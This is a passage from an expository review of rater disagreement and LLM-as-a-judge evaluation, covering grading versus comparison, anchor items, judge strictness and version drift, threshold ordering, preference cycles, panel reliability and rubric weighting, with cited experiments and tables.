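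Newer evidence favours comparisons, though it comes from a different field. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both grade and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they graded them. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality judged, and they kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

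Comparisons also contain errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated a comparison of two chatbot answers chose the same one 68% of the time. The share was 73.9% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". These figures come from only 75 comparisons, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found inconsistent choices and preference cycles among 20 graduate students, especially on harder questions. Some of the conflict between grades and comparisons must therefore come from raters' inconsistency, which would appear even if they used the same method twice.

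### Error or a difference of values

Corrections for severity assume that raters perceive one order and report it imperfectly. This assumption is reasonable for questions such as whether a scan shows a tumour. But if raters disagree because they value different things, a correction that pulls them towards one order removes the opinions the developer wanted to collect.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows that the choice between these readings affects how a developer should score a system. Suppose two automatic moderators label three comments. Raters split 95 to 5 on the first comment and 55 to 45 on each of the other two. Moderator A contradicts the majority only on the first comment, and moderator B only on the other two.

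| | Matches with the majority | Average agreement with a single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 2 of 3 | 38% |
| Moderator B | 1 of 3 | 62% |

If disagreement reflects legitimate differences, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a system against each rater separately and averaging the results, which puts B first. They recommend the same when a correct answer exists but mistakes on clear cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones.

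Resnick and colleagues prove that a majority vote of three raters can reverse an order that a single rater gets right, even if there is a correct answer and all mistakes matter equally. Suppose system Y is right and system X is wrong on nine yes/no items. Each rater is right 90% of the time on two of the items and 40% of the time on the other seven. A single rater agrees with Y on 4.6 items on average and with X on 4.4. The majority of three independent raters is right more often on the two easy items but less often on the seven hard ones, so on average it agrees with Y on only 4.4 items and with X on 4.6.

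The evidence suggests that raters disagree partly because of error and partly because their views differ. People who change their minds when they repeat a comparison are making errors or have weak preferences. But careless errors wouldn't explain why Black members of Generation Z agree more with one another than with everyone else, or why the gap between groups narrows when raters are asked about harm to others instead of harm to themselves.

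Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some raters' answers neither express nor misreport an opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no stable view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from harm data, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better, because removing people also changes whose values the panel represents.

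Consistency checks also miss raters who interpret the question differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", and each may grade consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the criterion in such cases, because correcting for severity or modeling each rater separately would not address the cause.

### Anchoring vignettes and shared reference items

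Having everyone grade the same reference items can separate thresholds from opinions. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and co-authors introduced a version of this for surveys, called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rated their own say in government and then that of several invented people described in short passages. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents in the raw answers, but the order reversed when King and co-authors measured each person's answer against that person's ratings of the invented people.

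For AI outputs, the anchors can be a few fixed answers that every rater grades. Suppose three raters grade harm from 0 to 4:

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Raters 1 and 2 give the new answer different grades, but both place it level with anchor 2, so thresholds can explain the difference. Thresholds can't explain why rater 3 considers anchor 1 the most harmful, since a rater with fixed thresholds never reverses the order they perceive. Rater 3 has either made a mistake or holds a different opinion. Asking for the grades again on another day would help show which, because a random mistake should not recur.

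The method requires raters to use the same thresholds for the anchors as for the new items. This requirement is easier to meet here than in surveys, because the anchors and the new items are of the same kind. But thresholds can drift, as they may have on Arena, so raters need to see the anchors again periodically.

It also requires all raters to perceive the anchors alike, which they may not do if their values differ. Suppose all three anchors show stereotypes, which rater 2 considers more harmful than rater 1 does, while the two agree about violence. Lowering all of rater 2's grades by one would erase a real difference of opinion about stereotypes and make rater 2's grades for violence too low. Anchors on several types of harm would show that the gap between the raters isn't constant, but no set of anchors could show whether rater 2 perceives more harm in everything or has lower thresholds.

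Having raters agree on the score of a single anchor output doesn't make their other scores comparable. If two raters both give the anchor 50 out of 100, one may score everything else between 45 and 55 while the other uses the full range from 0 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that averages across raters are meaningful if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give each of them the same score. In a translation task, a correct and an incorrect version can serve as these two outputs, but this is harder for stories because people don't agree on the best possible one.

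Zhao and colleagues used the paintings whose grades the experts agreed on most as anchors. The anchors fixed the 1-to-5 scale, and comparisons determined the order. With anchors, two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. Selecting for agreement makes raters more likely to perceive the anchors alike, but it also excludes contested items, where a difference of values would show.

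If raters perceive different orders, a developer can estimate each order separately. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups people who label texts for racism into clusters with similar perspectives, then estimates a severity ranking for each cluster and the thresholds of the raters within it. This distinguishes strict raters from those who disagree about the order, but it produces several rankings whose scores can't be averaged because they have no common unit.

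## Experiments on language models as graders

Researchers can have a dozen language models grade every item several times, which would be too expensive with most human panels. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) spent about $460 on a fully crossed experiment of this kind. Twelve models from four providers each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English school essays, as the twelfth was no longer available. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

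### Strictness and the order of essays

ENEM essays receive between 0 and 1,000 points. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points more than the human graders, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points fewer. Yet all 12 models' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because it stays the same if a model lowers every essay's score by 200 points.

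Trained human raters differed far less than the models did. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores were about 1% of the scale apart, while those of the strictest and most lenient of the eleven models were 15 to 33% apart. The range tends to be wider among eleven graders than between two, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair.

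Constant differences in strictness can change the essays' ranking only if different judges grade different essays. The human ENEM scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. If Sonnet 4.6 and Llama differed from the human graders only by their constant offsets, Sonnet 4.6 would give an essay 180 points above average a lower score than Llama would give an average essay.

Sunkavalli also tested whether strictness affects which judge looks best, by ranking the 12 models on their agreement with human scores, correcting each model's strictness on the exam's five criteria, and ranking them again. The measure of agreement, unlike correlation, penalises scores that are consistently too high or too low. Sixteen pairs of models swapped order, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. Sunkavalli therefore found no evidence that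 correcting strictness reorders the judges, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.11. Sunkavalli did not test whether strictness changes the ranking of the essays.

Strictness also depended on the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the models gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did, on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, since the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human graders overrated. To avoid the artefact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. The models still compressed the scale on two of the four sets of essays, but not on the third, and stretched it on the fourth. Compression affects rankings by average score because a judge whose scores are close together influences the average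 less than one who uses the whole scale.

### New versions and anchor essays

All five of the version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

| Change of model | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

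An evaluator who replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 between two rounds of testing would see a 133-point decline even if the essays were equally good. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected such shifts not to affect it.

Essays that people have already scored can serve as anchors. Using 100 anchors to correct each version removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Anchors can also reveal that the version has changed. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a simple statistical test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

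Anchors improved the accuracy of individual scores less. The typical difference between a model's score and the human score fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and to 160 with 100. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction and 10% afterwards, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. Subtracting a constant makes different judges' scores more comparable, but it can't improve any one judge's ranking of the essays.

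The correction may not transfer to another task either. When Sunkavalli replaced the five criteria with a single overall score for the same essays, some judges became much stricter and others more lenient. The changes ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Disordered thresholds on a hate-speech scale

A judge can also have trouble using particular grades. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models grade 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the answers and checked whether its thresholds were in order.

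A threshold in this model is the severity at which two neighbouring grades are equally likely. Unlike the fixed cut-offs of a single rater, these estimated thresholds can come out in the wrong order. Suppose a safety scale has three grades, and an answer's severity lies exactly halfway between the two thresholds:

| Thresholds | Chance of "safe" | Chance of "borderline" | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
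| In order: −1, then 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Disordered: 1, then −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

With disordered thresholds, "borderline" is never the most likely grade. As answers get worse, the most likely grade changes directly from "safe" to "unsafe". Worse answers still get more severe grades on average, so the scale can rank answers correctly, but it distinguishes fewer levels of severity than it has labels. A developer who sent only "borderline" answers to human reviewers would miss most of the doubtful cases.

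Sachdeva and Boudol found ordered thresholds for milder questions, such as whether a comment is respectful, but no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The nine models still agreed closely about violence, at 0.758 on an index where 1 is perfect, which is possible when judges use the two ends of the scale consistently. The questions' wording may be partly responsible for the lack of order, because a comment either calls for mass killing or doesn't, so the middle answers rarely apply.

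Merging grades can put the thresholds back in order, but it produces more ties among the most serious items. The creators of the hate-speech dataset had already reduced the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to yes or no for human raters. Sachdeva and Boudol used those merged grades to compare the models' overall ranking of comments with the human one. The rank correlation was 0.916, so the models largely preserved the human order, but the comparison didn't include the grades that had failed.

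All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, but their strictness also varied with the subject. Among comments equally hateful on the human scale, all nine flagged those about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness would predict, and most flagged those about gay people less readily. These differences can change the order of comments even when a single judge grades them all, and correcting for the judge's overall strictness does not remove them.

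### Scale length and crowded grades

A developer could try to obtain finer distinctions by lengthening the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the shortest one:

| Scale | Human-model agreement (1 is perfect) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
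|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

These differences are modest, and the best scale depended on the task. Agreement was highest on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and on 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers, not the number of available grades, and doesn't show that six grades are better than 101.

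Ties are a serious problem with whole-number grades. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models grade each answer in a pair separately, then compared the grades with GPT-4's preferences. Most grades were near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answer GPT-4 preferred got a higher grade in only 17 to 50% of pairs, but an equal or higher grade in 75 to 94%.

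A scale from 1 to 10 separated more answers but also created more reversals. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the results were:

| Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

When the longer scale broke a tie, it put the tied items in the right order nearly three quarters of the time. This is better than breaking ties at random, but the extra grades add noise as well as information.

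Girrbach and colleagues obtained finer scores from the probabilities that a model assigns to each grade before choosing one. Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 60% chance of a 4, with the other 40% on a 5 for the first answer and on a 3 for the second. Both will probably get a 4, but their average grades are 4.4 and 3.6. On tests with pairs of answers, this method matched or improved on ordinary grades, by up to five percentage points on average. However, because the method averages grades, renumbering them while keeping their order could change which answer ranks higher, unless one answer's probabilities stochastically dominate the other's, as they do in this example.

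### Constant offsets from human grades

Models can give chatbot answers high grades without being lenient in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. On six of seven datasets with ordinal grades, all four judges graded lower on average than people did. The gap was largest on essays by learners of English, where the human grades put 36.3% of cases in the top two levels and no language model or version of Jev put more than 4.2% there.

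Some of that gap comes from how Rao and Callison-Burch combined the human grades. Nearly half of the essays' average grades fell exactly between two levels, and they rounded these up. Another model, Perplexity's Decider, graded the essays 0.46 levels lower than the rounded human grades but only 0.23 levels lower than the unrounded averages. Its gap disappeared when they rounded the halfway averages down instead.

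Such an offset disadvantages a system if a model grades its answers while people grade a competitor's. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but did not test this by adding the conventions or sample answers for each grade.

### Contradictions and circles

A judge's grades can also conflict with its own choices between answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23 to 37% of pairs for four models, including GPT-4o. These figures include every case where the judge gave equal grades but preferred one answer, or gave different grades but declared a tie, so they overstate outright reversals. Scoring answers on a 100-point scale, using the judge's probabilities for each grade, reduced the rate from 23.3% to 14.9% for the most consistent of the four models and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

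Published rates of circular preferences range from zero to more than half, mainly because researchers count different things. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a circle in a quarter of sets of three answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports circles in 4.7% of the sets tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Other researchers have the model make each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted only sets in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, and found circles in at most 1.7% of them. Some samples were small. For example, finding no circles in 117 sets is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

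Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two texts were swapped. Six judges, tested on two collections of school texts, never preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. However, in 4 to 29% of all sets of three texts, a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. These inconsistent ties may be harmless, since the differences between A and B and between B and C could each be too small for the judge to detect while the difference between A and C is large enough.

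Wang and colleagues count such ties as violations, and they report the share of larger sets that contain at least one. For sets of five answers, each of which contains ten sets of three, the rates were 15 to 55%. They reduced these rates by adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders:

| Order of presentation | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 70% | 20% | 10% |
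| B first | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Sum | 110% | 70% | 20% |

The two most likely verdicts conflict, so the usual method records a tie. The sum instead favours A, because the judge was more confident when it chose A. With this change, the share of sets with a violation fell from 54.7% to 17.8% for the least consistent model and from 24.3% to 6.0% for GPT-4o. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and a tendency to prefer the first answer cancels out only if it is about equally strong in both orders.

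*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes another repair, which removes the fewest comparisons needed to eliminate every circle. If each pair has one verdict, this gives the same ranking as the Kemeny rule. Removing comparisons this way always makes the preferences consistent, but a discarded verdict may have been correct.

A judge's consistency matters most on pairs of texts that differ greatly in quality. When Brocai and Becker swapped the order of school texts in each pair, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings had similar correlations with the human ranking, 0.68 and 0.69. Across judges, consistency on pairs that people ranked far apart predicted the accuracy of the final ranking much better than overall consistency did. Mistakes between nearly equal texts hardly change a ranking, but misjudging a very good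 text against a very bad one can move both a long way.

This is less reassuring for a leaderboard of similar models or for training that compares many answers from one model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested the training setting with six answers from the same model to each question. It found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having judges write their own rubric before comparing answers reduced changes of verdict by 16.1% and contradictions within the ranking by 11.0%.

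### What averaging can remove

Averaging a judge's grades over repeated calls reduces random variation. In Girrbach and colleagues' experiment, even the most stable judges gave their own most common grade only 70 to 80% of the time. Averaging can also separate tied answers, since grades of 4, 4 and 5 average 4.33, while three 4s average 4. But it can't correct strictness, a bias against a certain kind of answer, or an error that the judge repeats every time.

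Sunkavalli's data show how little repetition may achieve. Among essays on the same topic, differences between the essays accounted for 56.7% of the total variation in ENEM scores, and the judges' strictness for 16.7%. Judges' differing opinions of particular essays accounted for 14.3%, and variation between calls for 7.8%. From these figures we can estimate how much of the variation in final scores would come from the essays under different designs:

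| Design | Share of variation that comes from the essays |
|---|---|
| A different judge for each essay, one call | 59% |
| One judge for all essays, one call | 72% |
| One judge for all essays, average of ten calls | 79% |
| Three judges for all essays, one call each | 88% |

One call to each of three different judges therefore works better than ten calls to the same judge. Even with unlimited calls, a single judge would reach only 80%, because repeated calls don't remove the ways it consistently differs from other judges.

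These shares measure reliability, not accuracy. If all the judges overrate essays with long words, the estimate attributes that shared error to the essays. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the most accurate model was further from a human score than the second human rater was.

Judges share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch selected Jev's 12 most confident wrong grades on each ordinal dataset. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong grade in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Not all of these verdicts were clear mistakes, since human raters had disagreed with each other in 62 of the 72 cases that had several raters. The panel's median grade was never a statistically significant improvement over its most accurate member.

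Panels can still improve consistency, by up to 15% in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes estimating each judge's reliability instead of trusting all judges in a panel equally. But if such a method infers reliability from agreement alone, judges that share a mistake will look more reliable than one that avoids it.

Panels of models are also less reliable on some tasks than on others. In Li and colleagues' study, the reliability of the models' average score was 0.96 for toxicity but only 0.57 for summaries, while the reliability of the human average was 0.95 and 0.93. The human panel was twice as large, but doubling the number of models would raise their reliability on summaries only to about 0.73, if the new models agreed with the others as much as the existing ones did.

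In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (October 2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues had 17 small open-weight language models grade the 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan had reexamined. They fitted separate Rasch models to the human grades and the language models' grades. The rank correlation between the two sets of quality estimates was only 0.371, but it rose to 0.688 when they used only the seven larger language models and the three human experts. Much of the initial disagreement therefore depended on which graders they included, as one would expect since the experts and crowdworkers hardly agreed with each other.

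Even the experts and larger models had trouble with different cases. For each summary and quality, Cong and colleagues measured how far the actual grades were from those the Rasch model predicted. The correlation between the human and model deviations was only 0.092. In the full panels, the language models deviated more on whether a summary matched the facts in its article, and people deviated more on coherence. A large deviation isn't necessarily an error. The Rasch model gives each summary a single overall level of quality, so a fluent but inaccurate summary won't fit it well. But if people find a case easy and models don't, asking a person is more likely to help than adding another model. Cong and colleagues could partly predict these cases from features of the articles and summaries, so an evaluator could send some of them to people before any model graded them.

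## Experiments on rubric scoring

Many rubrics list criteria without weights, so a judge can grade every criterion correctly and still have no basis for choosing a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words.

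| Criterion | Passed by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of A | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The rubric allows both weightings, which produce different winners, so it supports neither. A rubric supports a verdict only if every weighting it allows produces the same winner, as with Greco and colleagues' necessary preference. Pan and colleagues use "silent value completion" to mean naming a winner without stating the extra trade-off the verdict requires.

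### Winners that the rule does not support

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to measure how often judges do this. It uses simple tasks, such as additions and unit conversions, whose answers a program can check. The five pass/fail criteria are correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In one pair of answers, both correctly say that 66 is larger than 11, but only A includes the required working and only B stays within the word limit.

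In the main test, the judges saw only which answer each criterion favoured (for this pair, the results were same, A only, same, B only and same), not the answers themselves, so they had nothing to misgrade. They were told to name an answer if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, to call the pair equal if every criterion tied, and to call it underdetermined if the criteria conflicted. They were also told not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

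Six open-weight models judged 4,200 pairs without step-by-step reasoning. All six were right on all 2,566 pairs in which one answer dominated and on all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, however, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases:

| Judge | Named a winner | Named the same winner after A and B swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
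| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

In all 577 choices that stayed the same after the swap (the total of the last column), the judges picked the answer that won more criteria. Their stable choices therefore followed the majority rule that the instructions had forbidden. When the criteria split evenly, no judge made a stable choice. Counting criteria gives them equal weight, which may be a reasonable policy, but that should be the developer's decision.

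The 577 stable choices are about a quarter of the 2,233 winners that the judges named before the swap. The others depended on the order of the answers. GLM-4-9B, for example, chose the first answer in both orders on 766 pairs.

Judges name a winner even more often under ordinary instructions. When Pan and colleagues asked the same models which answer was better overall in 849 of the conflicting pairs, with ties allowed, the models named a winner 97 to 100% of the time. The instructions permitted this, but the resulting ranking contains trade-offs that nobody wrote down.

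### What reasoning fixes

Reasoning almost eliminates violations of an explicit rule. Three models judged every possible pattern of five criteria in three formats. They named unsupported winners in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts (21%) with reasoning off, but only twice with it on. The format also mattered a great deal without reasoning. Qwen3-8B named unsupported winners 79% of the time when it read the pattern as a list of words and 8% of the time when it read a table.

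But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the full answers to 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, making 400 judgements under each set of instructions. When the instructions included the rule, it never named a winner. When they left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 judgements, even though its own criterion grades showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those, or 30% of the 400, it gave no reason for favouring one side. The required output format also differed between the two conditions, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

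Reasoning also doesn't make a judge's criterion grades match people's. In MultiPref, a public dataset, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For 23 pairs, all four agreed on which answer each criterion favoured, and the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements of these pairs, and three Qwen models did so in 54 to 86% of theirs. Whenever the judges named a winner, their own criterion grades showed no conflict, so they followed the rule. Checking only whether the verdicts followed from the grades would therefore not have revealed that the grades differed from people's.

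### Whose criterion grades

Raters also differ in their criterion judgements. Pan and colleagues used the dominance rule to predict the overall preferences of 80 MultiPref raters from each rater's own criterion judgements. On 2,707 comparisons, the rule was wrong 16 times, or 0.6%. When they replaced each rater's criterion judgements with the average of the other three raters', it was wrong 780 times, or 28.8%. Averaging wasn't the cause, because using a single other rater's judgements gave an error rate of 29.9% on a slightly smaller set of comparisons.

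Criteria probably explain preferences less well than the 0.6% suggests. Raters who have just judged each criterion may choose an overall winner to match, or they may pick the winner first and fill in the criteria afterwards, as the Bordeaux wine judges seemed to do. The 28.8% may be little more than ordinary disagreement about which answer is better, which breaking quality into three criteria does not remove. A rubric score based on a panel's grades can therefore summarize the panel fairly but still be a poor guide to what any particular member prefers.

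### The price of deciding more pairs

If a developer needs a winner for every pair, someone has to decide how to trade off the criteria. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE. Its participants compared AI models on task performance, communication style, interaction fluidity, and trust and safety, and also chose an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, because an answer that is better on one criterion is usually at least as good on the others.

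They then declared that every criterion has a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. A model that wins three criteria and loses one now always wins overall, since its lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. One that wins two, loses one and ties one may have no lead at all (0.40 − 0.40), so that comparison stays undecided. Exactly equal weights would decide it. The more the criteria conflict, the more often the rule contradicts the rater's own overall choice:

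| Result on the four criteria | Comparisons | Rater chose the other model overall |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three to one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two to one, with one tie | 2,222 | 13.1% |

The percentages leave out comparisons that the rater called a tie overall. The last row follows from Pan and colleagues' totals for equal weights.

Among the three-to-one comparisons, the error rate was 6.2% when the loser scored higher only on trust and safety, and 2.8% otherwise. Raters may therefore give safety more weight than the declared range allows, although the difference is based on only 28 errors. If the range is widened to include safety weights up to 0.55, the comparisons where the loser scored higher only on safety become undecided.

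Weights fitted to individual raters had the same problem. In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues narrowed each rater's possible weights using up to four of that rater's earlier verdicts on conflicting pairs. This decided 110 more comparisons than dominance did. Of the 106 in which the rater had a preference, the fitted weights got 16 wrong (15.1%). A developer can reasonably use such weights, but should report the verdicts they add separately from those decided by dominance.

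### Weighting criteria by importance

Many rubric systems weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can rank a worse answer higher. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of France. An answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly says Paris, because two criteria for style outweigh one for correctness. In another example, three overlapping criteria reward the same recommendation, so an answer that makes it outscores one that explains both benefits and drawbacks.

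Asking a language model to assign all the weights at once helped very little in their tests. Their own method breaks the task into smaller judgements:

1. A model reads the user's prompt and the rubric, but no answers, and says which of two criteria matters more. It does this for every pair of criteria, in both orders.
2. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should weigh a fixed number of times as much as the other. Otherwise the two should weigh the same.
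3. A standard calculation (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios) turns all these comparisons into one set of weights.
4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view. The new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The criteria and pass/fail verdicts were identical for every method, so only the weights differed. The figures are the percentages of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with a tie counting as half:

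| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights assigned all at once | Correlated criteria weighted less | Importance compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

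Weighting criteria by comparing their importance in pairs gained an average of 2.6 percentage points over equal weights. Giving correlated criteria less weight, without considering importance, gained 1.7 points, which suggests that double counting causes much of the harm from equal weighting. Some of both gains may come from breaking ties, since two answers often pass the same number of criteria and equal weights can't separate them. Yang and colleagues chose their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate its results.

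### Turning verdicts into numbers

Giving criteria equal weights doesn't give them equal influence if the scores reflect the judge's confidence. Some systems score a criterion by the log-odds of the judge answering "yes" rather than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. With equal weights, a criterion with three times the gain of another has three times the influence on the ranking.

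Suppose X meets the first two of three criteria and Y meets only the third:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average | Average after limiting scores to between −3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | −9 | −1 | 1 |
| Y | −3 | −3 | 9 | 1 | −1 |

The judge is right about all six verdicts, but Y ranks first even though X meets one more criterion. Fan and colleagues divide the difference between two answers' average scores into three parts. The first comes from meeting more criteria, and equals the average gain from meeting a criterion times the difference in the number met, divided by the total number of criteria. The gains here are 6, 6 and 18, which average 10, so this part puts X ahead by 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. The second part comes from the unequal gains, and puts Y ahead by about 5.3 because Y meets the criterion with the gain of 18. The third, the judge's deviations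 from its usual scores, is zero here. Y therefore leads by 2 overall.

Rescaling every criterion to equalize the gains made the rankings worse in five of six tests by Fan and colleagues, even though they used the correct verdicts, which a developer wouldn't normally have. On PointRubric, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell whether answers meet the criterion, and rescaling magnifies its errors on that criterion along with its correct distinctions.

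Unequal gains can also help. Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores without equalising the gains. For each group of answers, their method divides the scores into a low and a high cluster. It raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median and lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median. In the example, the limits are −3 and 3, and X ranks first.

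| Form of the criterion scores | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Pass or fail | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Limited log-odds | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

These figures are again shares of groups ranked entirely correctly. Pass/fail scores do badly mainly because they tie answers that should be ranked in order. The other three forms differ much less, and a single reversed pair makes a whole group count as wrong. Limiting the log-odds improved pairwise accuracy by less than one percentage point in every setting. On PointRubric, replacing Mistral-7B with the better judge helped far more than changing the formula.

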